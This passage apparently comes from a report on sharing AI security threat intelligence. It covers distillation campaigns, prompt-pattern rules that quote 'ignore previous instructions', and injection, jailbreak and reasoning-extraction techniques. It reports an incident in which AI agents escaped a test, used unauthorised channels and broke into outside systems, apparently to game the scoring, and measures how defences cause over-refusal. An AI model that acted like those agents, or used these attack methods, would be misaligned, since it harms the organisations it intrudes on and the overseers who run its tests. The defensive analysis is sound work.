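- A course of action describes a defence, such as blocking images from unknown addresses.

Other objects record how these are related, for example that the threat actor "uses" the attack pattern. A recipient's firewall can automatically load the address and remove it on the expiry date, while an analyst reads the rest.

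STIX is best suited to the lower levels of the pyramid. Version 2.1 has no standard object for a prompt or a model's answer, and no field for an attack success rate. Companies can add their own extensions, but if two companies describe prompts differently, neither can automatically use the other's records.

Model files are also hard to identify by hash, because further training changes the hash. Krawczyk and colleagues suggest similarity hashes, which give similar files similar fingerprints. For example, the fingerprints 10110010 and 10110110 differ in one of eight positions, so the software reports a near match. Bianco would put such hashes with tools, since they are harder to evade than ordinary ones. They may work less well for models than for malware, because thousands of harmless models may come from the same base model as a poisoned one, and all of them could look similar to it. Krawczyk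 and colleagues leave testing such indicators to future work.

### Pattern rules for prompts

A pattern rule for prompts works like an antivirus signature. It can search for exact phrases, compare a text's meaning with that of known attacks, or have a small language model judge whether the text fits a description. The invoice developer might flag any document that contains "ignore previous instructions" or asks the model to put text into an image address.

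Phrase searches are fast and give the same result on the same text at every company. But they miss paraphrases, translations, ciphers, and attacks spread over several messages that each look harmless. They also miss text in an image of an invoice unless other software extracts it first. Comparing meanings catches more paraphrases, but the recipient needs the sender's comparison model and threshold to get the same results. A language model used as a judge may itself be open to prompt injection, because it has to read the suspicious text.

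The share of a rule's alarms that are false also depends on how often its user is attacked. Suppose a provider handles a million prompts a day, of which 100 are attacks, and a rule catches 80% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other prompts. It flags 80 attacks and about 1,000 harmless prompts, so about 7% of its alarms are correct. If another provider handles as many prompts but gets only ten similar attacks a day, fewer than 1% of the same rule's alarms are correct. A provider that shares a rule should therefore include its error rates on attacks and on ordinary prompts, and the recipient should test it on their own traffic before using it to block anyone.

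### Adversarial distillation

The best-documented case of AI developers sharing intelligence about attackers concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines adversarial distillation as the systematic and unauthorised use of a model's outputs or reasoning to help train, reproduce or improve another model.

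Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Many of the accounts came through resellers, which replaced banned accounts with new ones and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

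A provider can't detect a campaign like this by looking at accounts one by one. Tom's Hardware reports in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* that OpenAI recorded 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users over two days in July, an average of less than four per user. Anthropic reported that Moonshot sent it almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, an average of less than six per account per day. Many ordinary customers send more than that, so a provider has to work out which accounts belong together.

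Anthropic used several signals to do this. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) adds some unusual patterns of use to the list. Another provider would find some of these signals more useful than others.

| Signal | Use to another provider | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | Find the same names or email addresses | Resellers replace accounts quickly |
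| Network addresses | Find other accounts that use the same proxies | Honest customers may share a proxy |
| Payment methods | Link accounts that otherwise look unrelated | Sharing them raises privacy problems |
| Many accounts active in step | Look for the same pattern in her own logs | A large customer's software may look similar |
| Repeated prompt structure | Search for the same template | The attacker can rewrite the template |
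| Full use of a new account from the first day | Add a check at sign-up | Some legitimate customers also start this way |

The first three signals describe the customer, so a provider of image or speech models could use them as easily as a provider of chatbots. Prompt structure is useful only to companies whose models perform the same task. An image classifier that returns a label has no written reasoning to extract, though somebody could still copy it by collecting enough labels. Prompt patterns seem to help when they apply. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI used them to find a related cluster of more than 15,000 users.

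One method in the July campaign applied to several companies because their products had a similar design. OpenAI sends each customer's software an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning, which the software returns with the next request. The attackers copied this encrypted reasoning into a different conversation and asked a model there to decrypt it. Independent researchers had tested a related attack on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in which a weaker model from the same company wrote out the stronger model's reasoning. The attack stopped working after the companies acknowledged the researchers' report. Providers should test for this weakness if they send out reasoning in this way, but don't need to if they keep it on their own servers.

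### What is confirmed about the sharing

On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum. Hindustan Times carried a longer version of the story, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed that it took part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, so the evidence of Google's participation comes from unnamed sources, as does the claim that the companies share only a limited amount because they are unsure what antitrust law allows. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a proposed bill that would help with this uncertainty.

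Anthropic had already written in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities, but it did not name them. It also wrote that industry partners who had seen the same activity sometimes helped it identify the companies responsible. In September, OpenAI said it had passed its findings on the July campaign to the Forum. These statements make it fairly clear that the companies share some information, but none gives the number of user accounts that one company closed because of another's warning.

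The accusations come mostly from companies that compete with the accused. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* noted that none of the three accused labs had responded when it was published. In July, Moonshot denied making its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Anthropic traced some accounts to particular researchers through data attached to their requests, but its post doesn't include that data, so outsiders can't check the match.

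The advisory from the US agencies supports the accusations and extends them to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. Its details need checking too, because it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in late September 2025. The advisory also recommends subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. If the suspicion is wrong, an honest customer gets worse answers without knowing why, so a provider should be especially careful about doing this when it is acting on another company's indicator.

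In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported that attempts to recover the reasoning behind an earlier answer succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. OpenAI ran the test itself. Because both the model and the safeguards had changed, the figures don't show how much each contributed.

It is also unclear how much the hidden reasoning helps a copier. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained one copy of a model on another model's exact reasoning and a second copy on what ordinary users see. The first copy usually did better at first, but after further training it was ahead only when given the most computing power tested.

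### What threat reports publish and leave out

Developers' threat reports are usually most informative about aims and methods. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance and investment scam that often targeted American men in their forties who worked in medicine. The scammers replied to the men's posts about golf. Anthropic's September report names families of malware, an operator's online alias and a domain that imitates the French police. According to the radio station WDBO, it also includes fragments of malicious code and prompts. Google appears to have published less detail on distillation. Coverage of the April story mentions only a Google blog post about a rise in attempts to extract its models.

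Other developers would often need more than this to search their own logs. In its February post, Anthropic published an approximate distillation prompt, a harmless-looking request for expert data analysis. The prompt becomes suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, and the post doesn't give Anthropic's threshold. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's September post didn't say which models the campaign targeted, how often it succeeded or how many of the users had links to Moonshot. Guru and colleagues anonymised their data so that nobody could identify the attackers. Some of these omissions have good reasons, since a published threshold would show attackers how much they could do without being detected.

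### Reports cover only what a company detects

Threat reports can describe only activity somebody noticed, and the company whose product was involved decides what to include. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigations begin with its own detection tools, its enforcement team, partners and public information. An attacker who avoids all of these never appears in a report. Anthropic also says the cases in its September report are not typical misuse, because it chose the most notable and novel ones.

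Percentages in a company's threat report are hard to interpret because the report covers only the attackers the company detects. Suppose 1,000 careless and 100 careful attackers use the company's model, and it detects half of the careless ones but only a tenth of the careful ones. Its report will cover 500 careless and 10 careful attackers, so careful attackers will make up 2% of the report although they are 9% of the total. If the company learns to detect three in ten of the careful ones, their share of the next report will rise to almost 6% without any change among the attackers.

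Guru and colleagues found that the share of attackers with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of their study, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They included only accounts whose activity Anthropic knew enough about to classify. About 80% of these attackers used Claude Code, a tool for programmers, which may reflect Anthropic's products more than attackers in general. The study is good evidence that attackers use certain methods, but its percentages are not a sound basis for estimating how common those methods are on another developer's platform, and methods missing from the study may not be rare.

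### When the attacker is an AI agent

Threat intelligence analysts normally assume that a person chose the target. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the intruders were OpenAI's agents taking part in a cybersecurity test. OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems.

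Ordinary descriptions of attack methods still apply to much of what AI agents do. Hugging Face could block an address or repair a flaw the same way whether a person or an agent had used it, and catalogues such as ATT&CK already cover the exploitation of software flaws. Finding out who was responsible still matters, because an agent can be switched off by the company that runs it, while a criminal group can't be switched off by anyone.

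Motive is harder to fit in. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions an outside assessment by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. METR found that the attack seemed mainly aimed at working out how the test was scored. Knowing which companies hold valuable data would not have helped anyone predict that Hugging Face would be the target. The pyramid is also a poorer guide, because it ranks indicators by the time and effort an attacker needs to replace them, and an agent may need only some computing power to try again.

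Intelligence about human attackers can remain valid after the model changes, but when the attacker is itself a model, a new version may behave differently and another company's agent may never do the same thing. To judge whether her own agent could do it, a developer needs to know how the first agent was trained, what task and permissions it had, and which safeguards were off.

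## Using shared records while building a model

Suppose the invoice developer joins a software engineer, a data engineer and a tester to build an agent. They take a vision-language model with openly available weights and train it further on invoices. The agent will read a customer's email, extract the details from attached invoices, compare them with earlier ones and schedule payments. During the project the team receives five records, all invented, one for each kind of shared information:

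- An advisory says that versions of an image library before 4.2 run code hidden in certain picture files.
- A catalogue entry describes a technique: instructions printed on a photographed receipt made another company's agent approve an expense claim.
- A researcher publishes an attack artifact, an invoice with faint computed noise that made another vision-language model misread the total.
- A bank warns of criminals who send copies of real invoices with changed bank details, and lists 12 internet domains they use.
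- Another developer recommends a countermeasure, a paragraph of warnings in the model's standing instructions. On its text chatbot, the paragraph cut successful prompt injections from 40% to 4%.

### Deciding whether a record applies

The team first checks whether its agent has the features that the attack needs. The library flaw matters only if the agent uses an affected version of the same component and an attacker can feed it a file. Printed instructions can reach the agent only if it accepts pictures from strangers, and they do damage only if it has permission to do something harmful. The noisy invoice probably works only if the agent's model is related to the one attacked, because somebody computed the noise for that model's weights. The bank's warning applies however the agent is built, since the criminals want money from anyone who pays invoices.

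For altered images, which part of the lineage matters seems to depend on the attacker's aim. *Robust CLIP* (2024) reports attacks that worked on models with the same ordinary vision network, whatever language model or connector they had. In *Robust-LLaVA* (2025), altered images transferred well between models with related vision networks, but only to a limited extent between models that shared just a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues got no transfer from a shared vision network, but their images had to make a model write forbidden content, while those in *Robust-LLaVA* only had to make a caption or answer wrong. The noisy invoice also only has to cause a mistake, so the team should find out which vision network the other model used.

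If the agent lacks something the attack requires, the record does not apply. Otherwise, the team needs to find out whether anybody has reproduced the attack on this model and whether the recorded countermeasure works on it. Until somebody runs the attack, the right entry is "not tested". This is easy to confuse with "does not apply" because neither record appears in a list of successful attacks.

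A test attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model's robustness. *INFUSE* (2026), a study of prompt injection against agents, found that attacks compromised 19.6% of runs on average but only 3.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper warns against reading the low figure as robustness, because a spending limit had cut those runs short. The invoice team could make a similar mistake with the noisy image. Its software shrinks every picture before it reaches the model, which may blur the noise away. If the attack fails for that reason, the team will have learned little about the model.

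Even when an attack fails in a proper test, some doubt remains about whether it could work. For *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), researchers took prompts that had drawn refusals and reworded each one 25 times, for 3,274 runs on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The models still refused more than 94% of the time, but the exceptions were unevenly spread, so a single refusal is weak evidence of how close a prompt is to working. If an attack fails in all of *n* independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. That upper limit is about 14% after 20 failures, and lowering it to 1% takes 300. The team therefore records "not reproduced" with the number of attempts and the model version, and uses "does not apply" only when it can name the missing feature.

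| Record | Decision | Test | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image library | Applies, because the agent opens attachments with version 4.1; upgrade at once | Open the advisory's sample file in an isolated copy of the product, before and after upgrading | Software engineer |
| Printed instructions | Could apply, because strangers can send pictures and the agent can pay; limit its permissions and test | Make 60 invoices with different instructions, try each five times and count the payments | Tester |
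| Noisy invoice | Not tested; both models use the same vision network | Try the original at full size, then compute new noise on the team's own model | Invoice developer |
| Bank's warning | Applies whatever the model; block the domains and check changed bank details | Search stored email for the domains, then send a forged invoice through the product | Data engineer |
| Warning paragraph | Do not adopt yet | Run attacks and ordinary invoices with and without it | Tester |

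Only the owner may close the record. This matters even in a team of four, because the paragraph of warnings could easily go into the product untested if everyone assumes that somebody else has tested it.

### Design

Shared records are easiest to act on while the team can still change what the agent is allowed to do. At this stage, the records help the team write a threat model, which describes who might attack, by what route and with what result. MITRE lists threat assessment among the intended uses of ATLAS. The team gets an attacker and an aim from the bank's warning, and a route from the catalogue entry. Together, these suggest that the main threat is a criminal emailing an invoice that makes the agent pay the wrong account.

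The team decides that the agent may pay only accounts the customer has already approved. A person has to confirm any new account by calling the supplier on a number already on file. This rule works against forged invoices and printed instructions, and it will still work if the team replaces the model.

Some evidence supports putting such controls outside the model. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers tried to extract secrets they had placed in a model's instructions. An output filter prevented every leak in 15,000 attacks, while each defence that relied on the model had at least one severe failure. In a comparison across model families, all three models eventually leaked all their secrets. The task suited a filter because a developer knows in advance which secrets must not appear. The invoice team has a similar advantage because it has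 a list of approved accounts, but no such list exists for "harmful advice".

### Data collection

The team did not collect the base model's training data, so it can only compare the downloaded file with the publisher's hash and record the exact revision in its bill of materials. The team fully controls the 20,000 customer invoices it will use for further training. The data engineer searches them for the 12 domains, because forged invoices marked as correct could teach the model that a sudden change of bank details is normal. She sets the forgeries aside for the tester instead of deleting them.

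She also searches for text that resembles prompt injection, but she reads the matches before removing any. "Please ignore our previous invoice" is an ordinary sentence in business correspondence, and a filter that deleted every document with similar wording would leave the model with no harmless examples of it.

Removing malicious documents doesn't make the remaining data safe to train on. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes earlier research in which harmless examples also weakened a model's safety training, and those with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to do the most damage. The team's invoices are mostly lists of numbers, and it can't filter them out, so it has to measure the damage after training.

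### Training

During training, the technique is more useful than any single artifact. The invoice developer writes several hundred invoices with printed instructions and pairs each with the correct behaviour, which is to extract the invoice details, ignore the instruction and flag the document. Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use exchanged information in much the same way. The tester keeps some kinds of instruction out of the training set so that the model can't do well on them just by remembering them.

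Training on attacks can make a model reject harmless tasks. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) describes defences that did this because they had learned to react to superficial features, such as attack-like words or the position of a request. To reduce this risk, the developer adds harmless examples that resemble attacks, including the sentence about the previous invoice.

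The other risk is that training on the invoices erases the base model's safety training. According to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), attack success can rise sharply after training on harmless data, sometimes reaching its new level after as few as 100 examples. A model that starts with more safety training may keep more of its protection. In *LoX* (2025), after further training, attacks succeeded 33% of the time on a model that had received 22,500 safety examples and 15% of the time on one that had received 65,600. So once the team has trained its own version, a record that the publisher tested on the base model goes back to "not tested".

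If refusals have weakened, the team may be able to restore them using the base model. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes writing the base model's refusal direction, described earlier, into the weights of the further-trained model. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) reports that a similar correction could transfer between a 14-billion-parameter model and its 32-billion-parameter variant. The transferred correction improved safety and left usefulness broadly stable, though the strength of the effect varied.

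Such a repair would help if customers asked the agent for something dangerous. It is less likely to help against the printed instructions, because a request to pay an invoice is not harmful in itself. In *INFUSE*'s agent tests, no model explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs.

### Evaluation

The tester replays artifacts from the records unchanged, which is quick, and rebuilds techniques for the team's own agent, which takes longer but from which she learns more. Cunningham and Dotter describe playbooks for the second kind of test. The initial playbooks cover prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, and the code lets the tester choose the model. In May 2026 MITRE still planned to release the code publicly.

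Suppose the published noisy invoice fails in all 20 attempts at full size, but noise that the invoice developer computes on the team's own model makes that model misread the total in 14 of 20. The developer would then record the artifact as "not reproduced" and the technique as "reproduced". Testing the library after the upgrade is just as worthwhile, because another package may have installed its own older copy, which would still let the sample file run its code.

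Short tests make defences look better than they are. In the study with the embedded secrets, a "sandwich" defence, which surrounds untrusted text with reminders of the real task, leaked in 0.4% of attacks over 25 rounds and in 3.8% over 277. The researchers warn that testing for fewer than 50 to 100 rounds may greatly overestimate a defence's strength. *GradShield* (2026) also notes that seemingly minor evaluation choices can considerably change a model's measured safety, so the tester should use the same prompts, judge and settings before and after training.

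A small team can't run every recorded attack hundreds of times, but it can estimate roughly how vulnerable its model is. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, predicted how easy a model is to jailbreak by comparing its answers with stored answers from models that had already been fully evaluated. With only ten prompts, their method scored 0.84 at picking out the most vulnerable quarter of models, where perfect selection scores 1 and random selection about 0.25. The team could use such an estimate to decide how much testing to plan, but not to predict which attacks will work.

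### Whether a defence works on another model

A countermeasure that works on one model may do nothing on another, because models react to it differently. Helm and colleagues write that developers design and validate most jailbreak defences on a single model. They tested how well one simple defence, which puts an example of an attack being refused before every prompt, works on other models. They used 99 attacks to choose the best of 220 such examples for each of 23 source models. They then tested each chosen example on 30 other models, drawn at random, with 550 attacks.

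To measure how similar two models are, they gave both the same prompts, converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and calculated the distance between the lists. This measure requires only the models' answers, unlike the one Angell and colleagues used for jailbreaks, so it also works for hosted models.

The defences worked less well the more differently the target behaved. When the researchers sorted the pairs of models into ten groups by behavioural distance, the correlation between distance and the fall in attack success was −0.88. Averaging within groups makes a correlation look stronger than it is for individual pairs, so distance doesn't necessarily predict the result for each pair this well.

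A shared developer was a poor guide to which models' defences would transfer. With a judge that searched for refusal phrases, defences from another model by the same company reduced attack success by 28.6 percentage points, which was statistically no better than defences from a randomly chosen source. Defences from the most similar model reduced it by 32.7 points. With a language model as judge, the gap shrank to 22.1 against 21.2 points. The advantage of using the most similar model is real but small, and the study covers only this one kind of defence.

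*AEGIS* (2025) shows the same problem more dramatically. Researchers tuned instructions for detecting prompt injection on GPT-4.1-mini, then used them unchanged on three other models.

| Model | Attacks detected with the starting instructions | Attacks detected after tuning on GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4% | 39% |

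The tuned instructions did best on another company's model and worst on a smaller one from the same company. Perhaps long instructions help only models capable enough to follow them. The starting scores also matter, because Gemini 2.5 Flash already caught most attacks before the tuning, which added only 36 of its 98 points.

A defence that makes one model safer can make another less safe. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested 11 defences on six small open models. With an instruction called PriorityGoal, the share of unsafe questions answered fell from 18% to 7.5% for a DeepSeek model but rose from 7.5% to 25.6% for a Llama model. The same instruction cut the Llama model's accuracy on school mathematics from 81% to 8%, so it may have disrupted that model's answers in general. The safety test used plainly worded unsafe questions, so results for jailbreaks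 could differ.

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, report a similar split for a defence that has the model paraphrase each prompt before answering it. Attack success fell from 45% to 5% on Llama 3.1 8B and rose from 50% to 60% on Mistral 7B. This is weak evidence, as they acknowledge. The rise on Mistral is two prompts out of 20, and their judge counted some refusals as successful attacks because of the curly apostrophes in them. Llama 3.1 produced most of the refusals they identified as miscounted, so its starting figure of 45% may well be too high.

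*Defending Jailbreak Prompts via In-Context Adversarial Game* (2024) provides some contrary evidence. Researchers developed defensive instructions on one model and found that jailbreaks succeeded only slightly more often when other models used them. The experiment involved four models, and the defence had gone through several rounds of attack and revision, which may have made it more general. The invoice team can therefore treat a recorded defence as a good candidate, but it can't use the reported fall from 40% to 4% to estimate its own results.

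Defences can also be difficult to move to another modality. Developers have trained many vision networks to resist altered images in classification, and *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether that resistance survives when the network becomes part of a model that also uses language. The paper attributes some networks' better results to earlier adversarial training on pictures paired with text. A network adversarially trained only on labelled pictures may therefore be a poor choice for the invoice agent.

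Developers should also check whether a defence described as general works across attacks, across models, or both. The defence in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) worked on collections of attacks other than the one it was fitted to, but the test used only one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B.

### What a defence costs

A defence that refuses every request stops every attack, so testing a defence only on attacks can't show whether it is any good. The example-based defences that Helm and colleagues studied largely made the models more reluctant to answer anything. On the source models, the share of harmless requests answered fell from 73% to 41% as measured by the judge that searched for phrases, and from 68% to 47% as measured by the other judge. On attacks that the researchers had not used to choose the defence, successful attacks fell by about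 as much as wrongly refused requests rose.

The cost also varies by model. Self-Defend, one of the methods that Zhang and colleagues tested, has a model scrutinise a request before answering.

| Model | Unsafe questions answered, without and with Self-Defend | Safe but sensitive-sounding questions fully refused, without and with Self-Defend |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 28% → 1% | 0.4% → 80.8% |
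| Gemma 2 9B | 11% → 0% | 6.4% → 53.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5% → 1.5% | 4.8% → 17.2% |

Mistral benefited most on the unsafe questions, but it became almost useless for the safe ones. Some defences also take much longer to run. SmoothLLM, which processes several altered copies of each prompt, increased response time and energy use by more than 400% on the Llama model.

For an agent, the relevant drawback is unfinished work. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) counts the tasks that agents failed with and without Llama Guard 4, a separate safety classifier. With Claude Haiku, failures rose from 10 to 20, and 18 of the 20 were refusals. With a Llama model, which had already refused many tasks, failures fell from 45 to 32. A developer who read only the Llama result might expect the classifier to help her agent finish more tasks.

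Shared test platforms can make it easier to compare how much defences impair a model's intended task. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing defences against prompt injection, measures both how often attacks succeed and how well the model still does that task.

### The decision to release

The invoice team tests the recommended paragraph on 300 attempts with printed instructions and 500 ordinary invoices. Attack success falls from 30% to 12%, a much smaller improvement than the other developer reported. The agent also wrongly sets aside 6% of ordinary invoices, up from 1%. A customer with 2,000 invoices a day would have to check 100 more by hand, which would take five hours at three minutes each.

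The rule about approved accounts takes less work. If 30 invoices a day name a new account and each call takes five minutes, the customer spends two and a half hours a day on calls. The rule also stops every payment to an unapproved account, however often the model follows the malicious instructions. It does not stop an attack that makes the agent overpay an approved supplier, as the noisy invoice could. The team therefore adds a second rule requiring ordinary software to compare each amount with the customer's own purchase order.

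With both rules in place, the team leaves the paragraph out. It also decides that the first version of the agent won't send email or load images from unknown addresses, because hidden instructions could make the agent leak data through either. An attack that still works on the model doesn't have to delay release if another control prevents the harm. An untested record is a better reason to wait, at least when the possible damage is serious and nothing else would stop it. If the team had no time to test the noisy invoice and no purchase orders to check against, it could still release an agent that prepares payments for a person to approve.

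After release, the team blocks the bank's 12 domains while they seem to be in use, and keeps watching for changed bank details. It reopens the relevant records whenever it changes the model, the libraries or the agent's permissions.

### What developers have documented

Public evidence that companies follow this procedure lacks detail. The Frontier Model Forum says information sharing among its members has led to improvements, but it does not link any of them to a particular finding. Repairs made after release, such as Google's fix for the leak in Bard, are easier to trace.

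Official guidance is still being developed. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) published *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* for NIST as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025. It applies NIST's general cybersecurity risk management framework to AI, and several of its authors work at MITRE. The comment period ran until 30 January 2026, and the project's page, now called *Cyber SI Profile*, lists its status as reviewing comments.

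Developers could provide better evidence in their system cards, the reports they publish with new models. For each outside finding they used, they could state where it came from, which version they tested, how many attempts they made, and how the defence changed the rates of successful attacks and wrongful refusals. They could leave out the attack itself, and a developer with a similar model would still learn which records to test first.

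## Known attacks as evidence about new ones

The invoice team tests its agent mostly on attacks that somebody has already recorded. Suppose the finished agent withstands all of them. It is tempting to conclude that the agent is secure, and the reasoning would go roughly like this:

1. The team tried each attack often enough to show that the agent resists it.
2. The recorded attacks are typical of those the agent will face.
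3. The agent can cope with attacks of this kind and has not merely learned these examples.
4. Attacks will stay much the same after the release.
5. Therefore, the agent is secure.

### What 300 failed attempts show

If none of 300 independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the rule given earlier. That may be too high, since a criminal who sends 500 forged invoices would then have a 99% chance of getting at least one through.

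The attempts may also be less independent than they look. If the team tried 30 attacks ten times each, its 300 attempts tested only 30 attacks. Even if those 30 were a random sample of a larger population, up to 9.5% of that population could still work. Trying 300 different attacks once each covers more ground, but it can miss the many jailbreaks that work only sometimes. With a limited budget, the team could try everything once and then repeat the attacks that came closest to working.

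### Why recorded attacks are not a random sample

The 1% limit holds only for attacks drawn from the same distribution as the test. Catalogues contain attacks that worked on at least one model and that someone noticed and chose to publish, often after the company had fixed the flaw, while attackers prefer attacks that still work.

Even when all the attacks are known, a change in their mix can change the average success rate against the same model. Suppose role-play prompts succeed against a chatbot 0.1% of the time and ciphers 8% of the time. If nine-tenths of the test collection is role-play and the rest is ciphers, the average success rate is about 0.9%. If next month's attackers are evenly split between the two, it rises to about 4%. A developer who knows the rate for each family of attacks can recalculate the average for a different mix, but not for one that includes a family missing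 from the collection.

Adaptive attackers, who design attacks with knowledge of the defence, are a bigger problem. A test on a fixed set measures average success, while an adaptive attacker looks for the best attack. If one prompt in a million always works, 300 randomly chosen prompts will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Nasr and colleagues got past twelve recent defences with adaptive attacks and argued that fixed tests overstate robustness.

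Running more attacks from the collection won't solve this. The invoice team also needs a tester who knows how the agent's filters and rules work and has time to look for ways around them. The collection is still useful for comparing versions of the agent, because the tester can run exactly the same attacks on each one.

### Learning from one example of each attack

A defence can protect against more than the examples its developer had. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, start from the view that developers can't block every jailbreak in advance but may be able to react quickly. Their method has three steps:

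1. The developer notices a successful jailbreak, for instance by checking the model's answers afterwards.
2. A language model writes many similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests.
3. The developer updates a safeguard using these jailbreaks and a set of ordinary prompts.

"Rapid Response: Mitigating LLM Jailbreaks with a Few Examples" tested five safeguards against six jailbreak strategies, using GPT-4o and two smaller open models. The best safeguard was a classifier that reads each prompt before the main model does. Given one example of each strategy, it cut attack success by 99.6% on familiar forms of the strategies and by 93.6% on unfamiliar variants. One strategy, for example, hid requests in a Caesar cipher or character codes in its familiar form and in Morse code in the variant. With these reductions, an attack that used to work half the time would succeed about 0.2% of the time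 in a familiar form and 3.2% in a new one.

This is a strong result, but the variants were all modifications of strategies the classifier had already seen, so the experiment doesn't show that the classifier would stop a seventh strategy. The variants also kept about 16 times as much of their original success as the familiar forms did.

Most of the benefit came from the generated jailbreaks. Without them, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% when the researchers generated the most. Another safeguard, which searched prompts for text patterns, cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than 15-fold but lost more of its effect on the variants. A developer who shares a working example may therefore help others more than one who shares only a filter rule, because recipients can generate variants of the example and train their own safeguards on them.

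The classifier refused only slightly more ordinary prompts than before. However, those prompts came from the same collection as its harmless training examples, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this probably helped. They also note that rapid response depends on someone noticing the jailbreak in time. It is a poor defence when a single answer can cause severe harm, and attackers who know the method may be able to design attacks that evade it.

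Later work supports the idea that defences generalise within a family of attacks. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a system that writes its own defence rules as attacks arrive in batches of 20. It started with no rules and improved quickly after the first batch. The paper attributes this to a rule learned from one example covering every attack with the same structure. The system seems to have faced one attack method at a time, so the results provide little evidence about whether a rule for one method helps against another.

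Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rapid Poison* that Anthropic uses rapid response in its safeguards. They show that doctored jailbreak examples can corrupt the updated classifier, so developers should check where shared examples come from before training on them.

### Detectors over ten months

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) studies how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date. Its dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary prompts from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

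The researchers then retrained the detector every week, treating the labels that the previous week's detector gave to new prompts as correct. Over the whole period, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks and the fixed detector caught 95.8%, with each wrongly flagging 0.1% of ordinary prompts. Using correct labels for every prompt brought no further improvement, because new jailbreaks usually resembled recent ones closely enough for the detector to recognise them. The method worked less well when the researchers began with only a week of labelled data.

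Attacks may change faster in reality than in this dataset. The researchers made about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by pairing 76 texts with different harmful requests, and they sampled the texts according to their popularity on a website. They also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it.

The retrained detector did badly on two kinds of computer-generated jailbreak that were missing from the data. Among the prompts that produced harmful answers, it caught 10% of those made with AutoDAN and 14% of those with nonsense suffixes.

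Piet and colleagues had more success with a second method, which tests what a prompt does. If a prompt produces a harmful answer, software replaces the harmful request with ten others, one at a time. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the prompt is probably a general-purpose jailbreak. This method caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts and 79% of those with nonsense suffixes, though it wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary prompts. It can find new attacks for analysts to examine, and the developer can then add them to the faster detector's training data.

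### Image classifiers trained against one kind of change

Researchers had already found similar limits in image classifiers. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on images altered in one way and tested them on images altered in other ways, such as with computed fog, snow or warping. They compared each model's accuracy with the best achievable by training directly against the attack used in the test. A score of 100 meant the two were equal.

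The table shows some of the models they trained against changes with a fixed limit per pixel.

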